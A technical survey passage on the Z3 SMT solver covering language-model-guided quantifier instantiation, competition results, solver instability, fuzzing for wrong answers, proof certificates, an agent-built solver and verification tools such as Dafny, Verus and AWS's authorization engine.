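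When the reason for `unknown` is `(incomplete quantifiers)`, `get-model` can still be useful. It returns a candidate that Z3 could not rule out, though the values may not satisfy the formula. Sometimes the candidate is a real counterexample, which the user can confirm by running the program on it. If the candidate is impossible, the fact that rules it out is often the lemma Z3 needs. For example, a candidate containing a list of length −1 shows that Z3 needs a lemma stating that lengths are never negative.

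### Language models as a source of instances

Choosing a useful instance or lemma takes insight, but the solver can check each suggestion with another query. The task therefore suits a language model, even though its suggestions may be wrong. Kunhang Lv and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have built two systems on this idea.

The first, AquaForte, asks a language model to define the functions in a formula. *LLM-Guided Quantified SMT Solving over Uninterpreted Functions*, by Lv, Dong and colleagues, tests it partly on sums of squares, where the task is to find three functions whose squares add up to a given polynomial for all inputs. For x² + 2x + 2, the functions x + 1, 1 and 0 work. MBQI looks for suitable values at individual points, whereas a language model can propose the whole expression x + 1, and Z3 then only has to check an identity. If the formula is satisfiable with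 the proposed definitions, the original formula is too. If not, AquaForte excludes that proposal and returns to the ordinary solver.

With 24 seconds per problem, Z3 alone solved 436 of 1,481 problems. With suggestions from GPT-4.1, it solved 785. Giving Z3 alone fifty times as long added only three problems, so lack of time did not explain these failures. Almost all the gain came from satisfiable problems, where the number solved rose from 303 to 649. For unsatisfiable problems, it rose from 133 to 136. This fits the method, since a suggested definition that works proves a problem satisfiable, but one that fails does not prove it unsatisfiable.

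The headline figure overstates the benefit for typical users because the researchers created 1,200 of the problems themselves. On the 281 problems from a standard collection, the number solved rose from 120 to 165.

The second system, LinguaArray, also addresses unsatisfiable formulas. *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (Lv, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from cases like a program that stores a negative number at position t of an array, despite a premise that every position holds a number of at least 0. Instantiating the premise at t gives the contradiction, but in real formulas, layers of auxiliary definitions can hide that term from Z3's triggers.

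LinguaArray asks the language model for two kinds of suggestion:

- **Instances of "for all" statements.** Each instance follows from the original formula, so if the instances are contradictory, the formula is unsatisfiable.
- **Extra conditions**, such as i ≠ j. Any assignment that satisfies the formula together with these conditions also satisfies the formula alone, so "sat" carries over.

A bad suggestion therefore wastes time but cannot by itself produce a wrong answer. Z3 alone solved 141 of 1,015 standard problems with a limit of 20 minutes each. With suggestions from DeepSeek-V3.2, it solved 701 within the same limit, which included the language model's running time.

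The researchers also replaced the language model with a program that made random suggestions of the right form. This version solved 436 problems, so more than half of the gain came from trying extra instances and conditions, even random ones. The language model made the greatest difference on unsatisfiable problems, where Z3 alone solved 28, the random version solved 50 and LinguaArray solved 164. A contradiction may depend on one particular term, which a random choice is likely to miss.

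Under the time limit, a version of DeepSeek that reasons at length solved fewer problems overall than the faster version. It often took nearly ten minutes per request, which left time for two rounds at most. On 137 problems that combined quantifiers, arrays and floating-point numbers, Z3 4.15.0 stopped with internal errors, so LinguaArray solved none of them with Z3.

The results also vary from run to run, because the language model makes different suggestions each time. With a newer DeepSeek model, three runs solved about 690 problems on average, but all three solved only 602 of the same problems. About one in eight of the problems solved in an average run therefore came back "unknown" in at least one other run.

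## Tests of Z3 itself: time-outs, unstable results and wrong answers

Unlike LinguaArray, Z3 on its own repeats the same search when given exactly the same input, but a change as small as a new variable name can turn a quick "unsat" into "unknown" or a time-out. Researchers measure this effect by rewriting formulas without changing their meaning. Competitions measure how many formulas a solver can settle within a time limit. To look for wrong answers, researchers use fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs.

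### How Z3 compares with other solvers

SMT-COMP is a yearly competition in which solvers work on formulas from a public library. In the main track, a solver has 20 minutes and about 30 gigabytes of memory for each formula. Under the rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026), a solver earns a point for a correct "sat" or "unsat", a wrong answer counts as an error, and "unknown" counts as neither. Other tracks test whether solvers can print satisfying assignments, find small contradictory subsets of the assertions, answer series of related queries, or make good use of many processors.

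The library records no answer for some formulas. If two solvers that made no errors on the formulas with known answers disagree on one of these, the organizers drop it. Otherwise they accept a solver's "sat" or "unsat" as correct, so a mistake made by all the solvers would earn points.

The organizers also leave out formulas that every solver solved in under a second in earlier competitions. If a class has more than 1,000 formulas, they take 500 plus a tenth of the number above 1,000, so a class of 11,000 contributes 1,500. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how solvers perform on the short, easy queries that many tools send to Z3.

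Each class has a code name, such as QF_BV, where QF means "quantifier-free" and BV means "bit-vectors". Bitwuzla-MachBV led this class in SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025), solving 38 more formulas than Bitwuzla, the solver it extends. Z3-alpha, a solver derived from Z3, won the class for linear integer arithmetic with quantifiers (LIA). SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the LIA logic in the Single Query Track* (2025) lists its score as 232 and its difference from the base solver as −2, which suggests that unmodified Z3 solved 234.

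| Class | Theory | Formulas | Highest score in 2025 | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QF_Equality | Equality and related theories | 3,821 | Yices2, 3,821 | OpenSMT, 3,820 |
| QF_Equality_LinearArith | Equality with linear arithmetic | 1,936 | SMTInterpol, 1,798 | cvc5, 1,795 |
| QF_BV | Bit-vectors | 10,703 | Bitwuzla-MachBV, 10,523 | Bitwuzla, 10,485 |
| QF_ABV | Arrays and bit-vectors | 7,574 | Bitwuzla, 7,555 | Yices2, 7,546 |
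| BV | Bit-vectors with quantifiers | 1,040 | cvc5, 952 | YicesQS, 886; Bitwuzla, 839 |
| LIA | Linear integer arithmetic with quantifiers | 300 | Z3-alpha, 232 | cvc5, 223 |
| ALIA | Arrays and integers with quantifiers | 1,537 | cvc5, 329 | iProver, 266 |

Z3 won none of these classes, but the top solvers differ very little on formulas without quantifiers. The theory matters far more than the choice among top solvers. Yices2 solved every equality formula, while the best solver for quantified formulas over arrays and integers solved about one in five.

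Researchers have also compared Z3 and cvc5 outside the competition. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) found almost no difference on formulas about equality and functions. With three minutes per formula, Z3 solved 7,500 and cvc5 solved 7,494. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) found that Z3 did better. On random samples of queries from bounded model checking, which looks for errors in all runs of a program up to a certain length, Z3 finished about 95% in 20 minutes and cvc5 finished 83%. On queries from symbolic execution, Z3 finished 100% and cvc5 finished 96%.

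Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, converted the queries from one program-verification project into a form that cvc5 accepts, and cvc5 solved only about 14% of them. This gap, the largest between the solvers, is due more to the test than to the solvers themselves. The queries favoured Z3 because the project's developers had worked with it and kept adjusting their proofs until it accepted them.

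### Small rewrites that change the result

A program verifier sends Z3 new formulas after an edit. If Z3 proves a formula before an unrelated edit and times out afterwards, the programmer has to rework a proof that was already correct. Developers call this behaviour instability.

Zhou and colleagues built the tool Mariposa to measure it. They collected 17,043 queries from six finished verification projects, most of them written in F\* or in Dafny, another language with a built-in verifier. The right answer to every query is "unsat". From each query Mariposa makes 60 variants by each of these methods:

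- **Shuffling** puts the assertions in a different order.
- **Renaming** gives new names to the variables and functions.
- **Reseeding** changes the number that determines Z3's random choices.

A query with 100 assertions has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, so Mariposa can only try a sample. It counts a variant as a success if Z3 returns "unsat" within 60 seconds. A query is stable if at least 95% of its variants succeed, unsolvable if fewer than 5% do, and unstable if the share is in between. A query is also unstable if the methods lead to different verdicts. Mariposa uses statistical tests to account for the small samples. The experiment ran more than three million queries and used 578 days of processor time.

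With Z3 4.12.1, the newest version at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable overall, and 5.0% in the worst project. At the overall rate, a project with 5,000 queries would have about 130 that an irrelevant edit could break. These rates probably understate the problem during development, because programmers repaired the most troublesome proofs before publishing the projects.

When Zhou and colleagues raised the time limit to 150 seconds, Z3 solved some queries that had been unsolvable, but the share of unstable ones barely changed. Shuffling exposed the most instability. In the worst project, 36.9% of the unstable queries showed up only under shuffling, and 3.9% only under reseeding. A developer who only tries several seeds will therefore miss many unstable proofs.

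The least stable project was the Dafny version of Komodo, a small security program that isolates other programs from each other. Another team had rewritten part of Komodo with a tool that keeps its queries in a decidable fragment. In that version, 0.52% of queries were unstable, compared with 4.27% of the Dafny queries for the features both versions share. Staying in the decidable fragment is a plausible reason for the difference, though the two teams also proved somewhat different things.

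Newer versions of Z3 often gave less stable results. Between versions 4.8.5 and 4.8.8, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Zhou and colleagues traced the instability of 192 of them to two of the 1,453 changes made between those versions. Both changes were short and affected the order in which Z3 stores the parts of an "or". Z3's developers had found the same two changes while investigating failures in F\*, and they merged a fix.

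Evans and colleagues looked beyond program verifiers, using 60,000 queries with shuffled assertions. They also measured instability by dividing the standard deviation of a query's running times by the mean, instead of counting successes. By this measure, a query whose variants take 1, 1 and 10 seconds is less stable than one whose variants take 100, 101 and 109 seconds, even if all six finish within the time limit. They called a query unstable if this ratio was reliably at least 1, and used success rates for queries with time-outs.

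| Source of the queries | Z3, random sample | Z3, hard queries | cvc5, random sample | cvc5, hard queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | 8% | 29% | 6% | 9% |
| Symbolic execution | 0% | 1% | 9% | 7% |
| SMT-COMP | 5% | 14% | 6% | 12% |

The percentages are the shares of unstable queries. A query is "hard" if at least one of the two solvers had timed out on it. Z3's 29% is therefore not typical of ordinary use, but it fits a broader pattern in the data that slower queries also vary more.

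### Why the results change

Z3 has to choose which atom to guess next and which instance to add first, and names and positions can influence these choices. Some variation in running time is unavoidable in a hard search, but Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues argue in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* that most of the instability users see comes from engineering problems that developers can fix. They spent several person-days on each of 11 unstable queries and found a specific cause every time. Six came from bugs in Z3, two from unsuitable settings, and three from a misunderstanding about triggers.

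One bug affected the lemmas that Z3 adds for repeated steps of equality reasoning. Z3 created new atoms for these lemmas without marking them as relevant, so they never reached the theory solvers. On three of the queries affected by solver bugs, every Mariposa variant timed out at 60 seconds. After the fixes, Z3 solved them in under a second. Mariposa had classed these queries as unsolvable, so success rates can miss instability too.

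The misunderstanding about triggers needs only two assertions:

- A(0) or B(0)
- for all x, neither A(x) nor B(x) is true, with the trigger A(x)

The assertions contradict each other at x = 0. If Z3 makes A(0) true first, A(0) matches the trigger and produces the instance that shows the contradiction, so Z3 returns "unsat", as a user would expect. But if Z3 makes B(0) true first, the "or" no longer depends on A(0). Z3's relevancy filter then keeps A(0) from matching the trigger, so Z3 never creates the instance and returns "unknown".

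Cebeci and colleagues changed Z3 to make these choices at random with equal probability. Half of the possible search orders led to "unsat" and half to "unknown". Z3 was working as designed, so the fix is up to the user, who can rewrite the trigger. Here, letting B(x) also trigger the rule would cover both cases.

The researchers examined only eleven queries and did not choose them systematically, so the results cannot show how common each cause is. A later study by the same four researchers is a better test because it fixes one cause and measures the effect on Mariposa's queries.

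### A fix for unstable instantiation

Program verifiers usually limit how long a chain of instances Z3 may build, since a matching loop could otherwise run forever. To enforce this limit, Z3 gives each term a generation number, which is 0 for terms in the original formula. A new term gets the number of the term that triggered it plus the weight of the "for all" statement. Z3 blocks any instance that would exceed the limit.

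Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, show that a term's number could depend on the order of the search. Their example has a limit of 3 and these assertions, in which both "for all" statements have the trigger f(x):

- f(0) > 0 and f(3) < 0
- for all x, f(x + 1) > f(x), with weight 1
- for all x, f(f(x)) > f(x + 2) > f(x), with weight 3

The contradiction needs the chain f(1) > f(0), f(2) > f(1), f(3) > f(2). If Z3 uses the statement of weight 1 throughout, f(1) gets number 1 and f(2) gets number 2. The last instance then has number 3, just within the limit, so Z3 returns "unsat". But if Z3 first applies the statement of weight 3 to f(0), it creates f(2) with number 3. The last instance would have number 4, so Z3 blocks it and returns "unknown".

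Since version 5.0, Z3 lowers a term's number when it finds a shorter way to derive the term, and keeps the lower number after backtracking. It also keeps the lowest number for each group of congruent terms, because any of them can replace the others.

The researchers tested the change on 55 of the queries that Mariposa had found to be consistently unstable. They ran Z3 on the original and 99 variants of each query, for a total of 5,500 runs. The number of "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, and the number of queries that returned "unsat" for some variants and "unknown" for others fell from 27 to 4. Time-outs hardly changed, falling from 1,813 to 1,779, which was still almost a third of the runs.

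The developers attached results for each query when they merged the change in May 2026. According to Z3's commit log, the change raised the number of variants proved from 48 to 99 out of 100 for a query about arrays, and from 74 to 100 for one about powers of two. The second query had seemed to need a higher limit in the earlier case studies, but the new numbering made it stable without one. Other queries got worse, including one that dropped from 98 proofs to 83 because of more time-outs.

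### Other remedies for instability

Some tools change the formula before Z3 receives it. One of them, SHAKE, removes assertions that seem unrelated to the claim and typically makes formulas three to ten times smaller. Its developers, who include members of the Mariposa group, attribute 78% of the unstable cases they observed to irrelevant assertions. Removing assertions cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, so "unsat" remains trustworthy. But if SHAKE removes an assertion the proof needs, Z3 will no longer find the proof.

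*Normalization* replaces all equivalent versions of a query with one standard version, for example by sorting the assertions and renaming the symbols. Perfect normalization would remove the differences caused by shuffling and renaming, but not those caused by reseeding. It is hard to compute, so *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) uses an approximation that works in most cases. This makes results more consistent, but that helps little if the solver is slow on the standard version.

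Evans and colleagues instead look for the fastest version of a query. In some cases the original query took nearly 16 minutes and the best shuffled one almost no time. They estimate that good ordering could cut Z3's time on hard model-checking queries by as much as 38% on average. This is a rough estimate of the possible saving, because the 38% measures how widely the running times spread around their mean. Nobody has yet shown how to pick a fast order without trying many.

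*Cazamariposas*, by Zhou, Shah and colleagues, presents a tool for programmers who want to diagnose a single broken proof. The tool identifies the quantified statements that may be responsible and suggests repairs.

The SMT-COMP competition could give solver developers a reason to work on instability. *Instability Track for SMT-COMP* (Shah, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed scoring solvers on how consistently they solve variants of the same query. The 2026 rules have no such track. The organizers shuffle formulas slightly, but only to stop solvers from recognizing them.

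### Finding wrong answers by fuzzing

Instability wastes time, but a wrong answer can do more damage. If Z3 wrongly returns "unsat" for a negated claim, a false claim appears to the user to be proved. A wrong "sat" is usually easier to detect because the values Z3 returns with it do not satisfy the formula.

The main difficulty in fuzzing a solver is knowing what the right answer should be. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (2020), Winterer, Zhang and Su start with two formulas whose answers they know. Take these satisfiable formulas:

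- x > 3 and x < 5
- y < 0 and y > −3

The tester adds a variable z to stand for x + y. Some occurrences of x can then become z − y, and some occurrences of y can become z − x:

x > 3 and z − y < 5 and y < 0 and z − x > −3

The old values x = 4 and y = −1, together with z = 3, satisfy the new formula, so "unsat" would be wrong. To fuse two unsatisfiable formulas, the tester joins them with "or" and adds the condition z = x + y, so "sat" would be wrong. The fused formulas make a solver handle combinations that its developers may never have tried.

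In four months, the three researchers found 45 confirmed bugs in the arithmetic and string solvers of Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. Twenty-nine were soundness bugs, which affect whether a solver's answer is correct.

The same researchers also tried a simpler method, replacing one operator with another of the same type. For example, x + y < 0 might become x · y < 0 or x + y ≤ 0. Testers do not know whether the new formula is satisfiable, so they give it to two solvers. If one returns "sat" and the other "unsat", at least one is wrong. The method cannot detect an error that both solvers make.

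A year of testing with this method found 819 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4. Of these, 184 were soundness bugs, 157 in Z3 and 27 in CVC4. The tests covered versions from around 2020, and developers had fixed most of the bugs by the time the study came out. The solvers' default modes had 489 of the 819 bugs, and the rest appeared only with other settings. The counts depend on where the testers looked, so they do not measure how often an ordinary query gets a wrong answer. The winning solvers in the seven competition classes above made no errors.

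Fuzzers can also look for formulas that a solver should be able to decide but doesn't. Janus makes a formula slightly stronger or weaker in ways that preserve its answer, and reports cases where the solver unexpectedly returns "unknown". It found 26 confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5 in the summer of 2021.

By 2025, researchers were using language models to test newer parts of the solvers, such as theories that older fuzzers did not cover. Asking a language model to write each formula is slow, and nearly half of the formulas are not valid SMT-LIB. Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) therefore had a language model read the documentation once and write programs that generate terms for each theory. Their fuzzer, Chimera, inserts these terms into existing formulas and compares solvers. It found 43 confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5, and developers had fixed 40 of them when the researchers reported the results.

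### Wrong answers that Z3's developers fixed in 2026

Soundness bugs still turn up. One that the developers fixed in May 2026 made Z3 wrongly answer "sat" for a formula about arrays. In the formula, array A holds the value x at every position, array B holds y at every position, x and y are different, and A and B become equal after one write to each. If positions are 8-bit numbers, there are 256 of them, and two writes can change at most two. At least 254 positions still hold x in one array and y in the other, so the arrays cannot be equal.

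Z3 simplified the equation by comparing the arrays only at the positions where the formula wrote to them. The corrected version also requires x = y whenever there are more positions than writes.

In July 2026, the developers fixed a case in which Z3 returned "sat" with values that contradicted each other. It gave a sequence as 7, 0 but its first element as 6. Z3 had worked out the sequence without passing on its length, so another part of the solver had no record that the sequence had a first element. A user who turned on Z3's option for checking satisfying assignments would have seen an error message.

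According to Z3's commit log, release notes from the same month also list soundness fixes for character ranges in regular expressions and three for optimization, in which Z3 looks for the largest or smallest value. These cases and the string bug in version 5.0.0 suggest that strings and sequences, which were also one of the main targets in the fusion experiments, are a weak spot. But reports from users and fuzzers are not a random sample, and a theory with few known bugs may simply have had less testing.

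Some errors make Z3 crash. In July 2026, it crashed on a problem with integer polynomials after its engine for polynomial constraints compared two numbers near 0.29768 and got their order wrong. A check in the code would have caught the error, but the released version leaves such checks out to save time.

### Checking an answer with a certificate

Testing can reveal wrong answers but cannot show that a new answer is right. A certificate allows an individual answer to be checked. For a "sat" answer on a formula without quantifiers, the certificate is the satisfying assignment, which SMT-COMP checks with a separate tool, Dolmen.

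The competition has no equally simple check for "unsat". When a solver returns a contradictory subset of the assertions, the organizers run other solvers on the subset and accept it if more of them return "unsat" than "sat". Winterer and colleagues use only solvers without errors in that division, but those solvers could still share a mistake.

If a solver gives a proof with its answer, a checker can verify the answer without comparing it with those of other solvers. For the contradiction between x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y < 0, the proof only has to record how many times to use each condition. The checker then adds up the conditions in those amounts and gets 0 < 0.

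A clause learned during the search is also simple to check. The checker sets every literal in the clause to false and applies propagation. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause follows from the earlier ones. For the learned clause "not d" in the earlier example, the checker sets d to true. The other clauses then force x > 0 and y > 0, which the arithmetic solver's conflict clause rules out. The check doesn't depend on why Z3 guessed d or how many wrong guesses came before.

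Z3 can produce proofs in two forms. The older form is a tree in which each step names a rule and the statements it uses. Some steps record only that Z3 rewrote one term into another, or that a clause follows from arithmetic, so the checker has to find the missing reasoning. The newer form is a log of the clauses that Z3 received, learned and deleted. It can include hints, such as the multipliers for an arithmetic conflict.

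Some of Z3's preprocessing steps cannot record what they did, so Z3 switches them off when a user asks for a proof. The search may then take longer or fail. Even if it succeeds, it may differ from the original search. The proof then confirms that the formula is unsatisfiable, but it does not reveal bugs in the skipped steps.

Isabelle, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, has been used to replay Z3's proofs for longer than any other system. It accepts a theorem only if every step passes through a small core of trusted code. In 2010, Böhme and Weber described how Isabelle and a similar system, HOL4, can rebuild a Z3 proof step by step in their trusted cores. A bug in Z3 can then make the replay fail, but it cannot make Isabelle accept a false theorem.

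In October 2025, Isabelle still depended on a version of Z3 about 11 years old, because newer versions print different proofs. HOL4 had adapted to a newer version, but a volunteer who tried to do the same for Isabelle gave up. Isabelle's developers discussed dropping Z3 proofs and converting existing ones to another solver, veriT. To use Isabelle to check a proof from a current version of Z3, someone would first have to write new software.

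The developers of cvc5 have put more work into proofs. In *Flexible Proof Production in an Industrial-Strength SMT Solver* (2022), Barbosa and colleagues describe how they redesigned cvc5 to produce detailed proofs without disabling important parts of the search. It can print them in several formats, each with its own checker. Support for using these proofs in Isabelle was still unfinished in late 2025. When an Isabelle developer tried to prove that a = b implies f(a) = f(b), cvc5 stopped with a message that the required proof format was experimental.

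### A solver written by a language model

Certificates matter even more when no person has read the solver's code closely. Janota and Olšák had Claude Code, a programming agent, build a solver called LLM2SMT with the language model Sonnet 4.6. They wrote none of the code and inspected it only minimally. LLM2SMT handles quantifier-free formulas with equality and uninterpreted functions. It uses an existing SAT solver, CaDiCaL, so the agent mainly had to write the part that reasons about equality.

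The agent could describe SMT solving correctly from the start, but its first version of LLM2SMT did not handle "and", "or" and "not" at all. It also wrote a crude SAT solver even though the researchers had asked for CaDiCaL. A later bug produced wrong "unsat" answers for formulas with functions that take a truth value as input, because the solver could treat "true" and "false" as equal. The agent fixed such bugs by itself once it had a formula that produced the wrong answer. The researchers had it write a fuzzer to find those formulas by comparing LLM2SMT's answers with those of an established solver.

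With a limit of three minutes per formula, the finished program came close to Z3:

| Solver | Formulas solved | Within one second of the fastest solver |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 7,500 | 7,491 |
| cvc5 | 7,494 | 7,308 |
| LLM2SMT without theory propagation | 7,478 | 6,593 |
| LLM2SMT | 7,468 | 6,486 |
| LLM2SMT without preprocessing | 7,355 | 6,150 |

Preprocessing accounts for 113 of the solved formulas. Much of its value may come from one idea, which the agent devised after the researchers described the problem. The idea applies to chains in which each link offers two routes from one variable to the next, like the one on which the basic search fails. For each link, the preprocessing code compares the two routes and adds any equality that holds on both, so the chain no longer needs a search. However, an early version of the code did not simplify t = t to "true".

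This theory is the easiest in the competition, and Yices2 solved all of its formulas in 2025. The comparison does not show that an agent could write a competitive solver for strings or integer polynomials, where Z3 combines many partial methods.

Proofs were the hardest part. LLM2SMT writes a proof of each "unsat" answer for Lean to check, but Lean confirmed only 285 of 4,169. In 2,244 cases, Lean's automation could not complete a step that the agent had left to it, and most of the others ran out of time. Janota and Olšák had to write an example proof for the chains by hand before the agent could identify which steps it needed to spell out. Lean found no wrong proofs, but for about 93% of the "unsat" answers in this experiment, a user has only the fuzzing results to rely on.

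### AI-written changes in Z3

Language models now also write parts of Z3. Six of the seven changes from 13 July 2026 are credited to Copilot, GitHub's programming agent, in Z3's commit log. Three concern release notes and build scripts, and the other three change how the solver reasons, including the fix for the sequence whose first element was wrong. Copilot also wrote the May fix for arrays, with Bjørner as co-author.

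Another July change deals with remainders. Given certain "for all" statements about division, Z3 ran forever on the claim that a + b and a leave different remainders when divided by b. Copilot added a rule that removes multiples of the divisor, so both remainders become the same expression and Z3 returns "unsat" immediately. According to the change's description, the rule is safe even when b is 0, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

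A rule of this kind is useful because Z3 can apply it everywhere, but a mistake in it would affect every formula it matches. The array bug came from such a simplification. Copilot's changes to the solver usually include tests for the reported problem. The tests for the remainder rule show that Z3 now handles a + b, a + 2b and a repeated remainder, but they do not prove that the rule is correct for every formula.

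## Z3 in tools that check software

Most programmers who depend on Z3 never write formulas themselves. A tool translates their code into formulas, sends them to Z3, and turns the answers into proofs, error messages or test inputs. If the translation misrepresents the program, the tool can report a wrong result even when Z3 solves the formulas correctly.

### How code becomes a formula

This function computes the absolute value of x:

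```
function abs(x)
    if x < 0 then
        r := -x
    else
        r := x
    return r
```

Suppose the specification is that the result is never negative. The function has two paths. If x < 0, then r = −x, and if x ≥ 0, then r = x. The result must be at least 0 on both paths:

(if x < 0, then −x ≥ 0) and (if x ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0)

This formula is the function's verification condition. If it is valid, the function meets its specification. To test it, the tool sends Z3 the negation:

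(x < 0 and −x < 0) or (x ≥ 0 and x < 0)

Over the unbounded integers, −x < 0 means x > 0, which contradicts x < 0. The right-hand bracket contradicts itself. Z3 therefore returns "unsat", which proves the claim.

A signed 32-bit integer ranges from −2147483648 to 2147483647. Negating the lowest value gives 2147483648, which does not fit and wraps around to −2147483648. When x = −2147483648, both x < 0 and −x < 0 are true, so the claim is false.

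In the SMT-LIB version below, `ite` means "if-then-else", the names that start with `bv` are bit-vector operations, and `#x80000000` is −2147483648 in hexadecimal notation.

```
(declare-const x Int)
(assert (not (>= (ite (< x 0) (- x) x) 0)))
(check-sat)                        ; unsat

(reset)
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 32))
(assert (not (bvsge (ite (bvslt x #x00000000) (bvneg x) x)
                    #x00000000)))
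(check-sat)                        ; sat
(get-value (x))                    ; ((x #x80000000))
```

The "unsat" verdict applies to Python, whose integers have no upper limit, while the "sat" verdict applies to Java, where the negation wraps around. A tool that modeled Java's integers as unbounded, without further checks, would "prove" a false claim.

Few verification tools use bit-vectors, according to Bjørner and Nachmanson. A common alternative is to use unbounded integers and prove separately that no result falls outside the machine's range. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, works this way. For the absolute-value function, the extra condition is that −x ≤ 2147483647 whenever x < 0, and it fails at x = −2147483648. The programmer can then restrict the function to larger values of x, and the verifier has to prove that every call respects the restriction.

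Verus can also treat a single assertion as a statement about bit-vectors. For example, keeping the lowest nine bits of x gives the remainder when x is divided by 512 (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2024, *Verus*). Z3 proves this by translating it into circuits, and the rest of the proof can then use it as a fact about integers.

### Contracts and loop invariants

Verus, Dafny and F\* are deductive verifiers. The programmer gives each function a contract, which consists of a precondition that must be true when the function starts and a postcondition that must be true when it returns. When one function calls another, the verifier checks the called function's precondition and then assumes its postcondition without examining its code, which keeps the formulas small. Dafny translates the program into Boogie, a simpler language whose verifier generates the verification conditions.

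Loops need an invariant as well. Suppose a loop starts with i = 0 and s = 0 and runs as long as i < n, adding 3 to s and 1 to i on each pass. The precondition is n ≥ 0 and the postcondition is s = 3n. If the programmer supplies the invariant "s = 3i and i ≤ n", the verifier generates these conditions:

- **Start:** if n ≥ 0, the invariant holds for i = 0 and s = 0.
- **Each pass:** if the invariant holds and i < n, it still holds after the pass.
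- **End:** if the invariant holds and i ≥ n, then s = 3n.

Z3 can prove all of them with linear arithmetic, and together they cover any number of passes. They do not show that the loop ends, so Dafny also requires a quantity that shrinks on each pass, such as n − i.

If the programmer leaves out "i ≤ n", the last condition fails. The values i = 2, n = 1 and s = 6 satisfy s = 3i and i ≥ n, but not s = 3n. The loop never reaches these values, so the program is correct and only the invariant is too weak. An error message from a deductive verifier can therefore mean that the code is wrong, that the invariant is too weak, or that Z3 returned "unknown". The verifier accepts a condition only if Z3 returns "unsat", so an "unknown" takes up the programmer's time but does not make the verifier accept a false claim.

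### A verified authorization engine

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, used Dafny to write a replacement for the program that decides whether to allow a customer's request. More than 200 services together call this program over a billion times per second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes the four-year project.

The old engine was a Java program about ten years old. The team worked out a specification of its behaviour, wrote a new engine in Dafny, proved that the new engine met the specification, and translated it into Java. The specification and proofs take up 11,570 lines and the implementation 2,751. Another 1,557 lines describe Java's standard libraries.

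Efficient code can be much longer than its specification. Policies may contain patterns such as "photo-\*.jpg", where the star stands for any text. The specification defines matching in a few lines, but following that definition directly can take exponential time. The efficient version has 220 lines, including 111 that are needed only for the proof.

When Z3 proves all the conditions for a function, the function returns what the specification requires for every input. This conclusion also depends on the correctness of Dafny, the description of the Java libraries, and the compiler that translates Dafny into Java. The team wrote its own compiler because the standard one produced Java code that was slow and hard to read. Tests that compared the two compilers on random programs found several bugs in the new one.

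The proofs also could not show that the specification matched the old engine. The team proved 52 general statements about the specification, such as that a request is denied if any policy denies it, but compared it with the old engine by testing. Early tests found 13 differences. The team later ran both engines side by side on customers' requests and found seven more, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification. For example, the team had left milliseconds out of dates to simplify the proofs, but the old engine used them, which sometimes changed the decision. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests before AWS launched it in 2024.

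A third of the effort went into writing the specification, code and proofs, another third into the compiler, and the rest into testing. Some proofs were unstable, and at one stage most changes to the code or tools broke at least one, which delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team reduced the unstable verification conditions from 41 to 4, mainly by writing out steps it had left to the solver. This lengthened the proofs in the text-handling module from 300 lines to 1,100.

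The new engine makes decisions about three times as fast as the old one. Some of this gain probably comes from the rewrite, which the team could have done without proofs. However, the proofs made it safer to keep optimizing the code, and none of the team's later optimizations caused a wrong decision in the tests.

AWS took a different approach with Cedar, a newer language for access policies. The developers prove properties of a specification, write the program by hand in Rust, and compare the two on random inputs. This avoids having to trust a compiler from the proof language to Rust, but only testing connects the proofs to the program that customers use. The AWS paper *Verification Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023) presents a specification in Dafny, which the developers later replaced with Lean.

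### The effort that proofs require

The ratio of proof to code in the AWS project is typical. Lattuada and colleagues used Verus for parts of operating systems, storage systems and distributed databases, and wrote 31,000 lines of proof for 6,100 lines of code. Verified cryptographic code written in F\* is also widely used. Chakarov and colleagues mention that Firefox and the Linux kernel include code from the EverCrypt library.

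Restating a problem in a different fragment of logic can save much of this effort. One program verified with Verus keeps a table of which computer stores each part of a database. Proving one operation on this table correct took about 300 lines and several days. Lattuada and colleagues then restated the problem to treat the keys only as ordered objects, not as numbers. This put it in the effectively propositional fragment, where Z3 could check the proof automatically once the developer had written the invariant.

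Nearly all such figures come from people who built the tools or worked on the projects, and teams seldom publish projects that failed. The figures show what a skilled team can achieve, but not how often teams that start a verification project finish it. Lattuada and colleagues do mention one failure, from an earlier project in which they tried to verify a fast checksum program that used a table of precomputed numbers. Proving the table correct took so many hints to the solver that they gave up and changed the program to avoid the table. They mention this only to introduce a Verus feature that solves the problem by direct calculation.

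The reports also lack a comparison group. Nobody put the same four years of effort into a version of the AWS engine checked only by ordinary testing, so the project cannot show how many errors the proofs prevented that testing would have missed.

### Finding inputs that crash a program

Symbolic execution uses satisfying assignments instead of proofs. For example, a program might crash if x + 3 = 13, where x is a 32-bit input. A random value of x has a one in 2³² chance of causing the crash. A symbolic execution tool runs the program with a starting value such as x = 0 and records the condition that this run satisfied, x + 3 ≠ 13. It then sends Z3 the opposite condition, x + 3 = 13. Z3 returns x = 10, and the tool runs the program again with this input.

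With several tests in a row, the tool reverses one condition at a time and keeps those before it. An article called *SAGE*, which presents Microsoft's tool of that name, uses a program that compares four letters of input with "b", "a", "d" and "!" and fails if all four match. The starting input is "good". To reverse the test of the third letter, the tool sends Z3 this formula:

letter 1 ≠ "b" and letter 2 ≠ "a" and letter 3 = "d"

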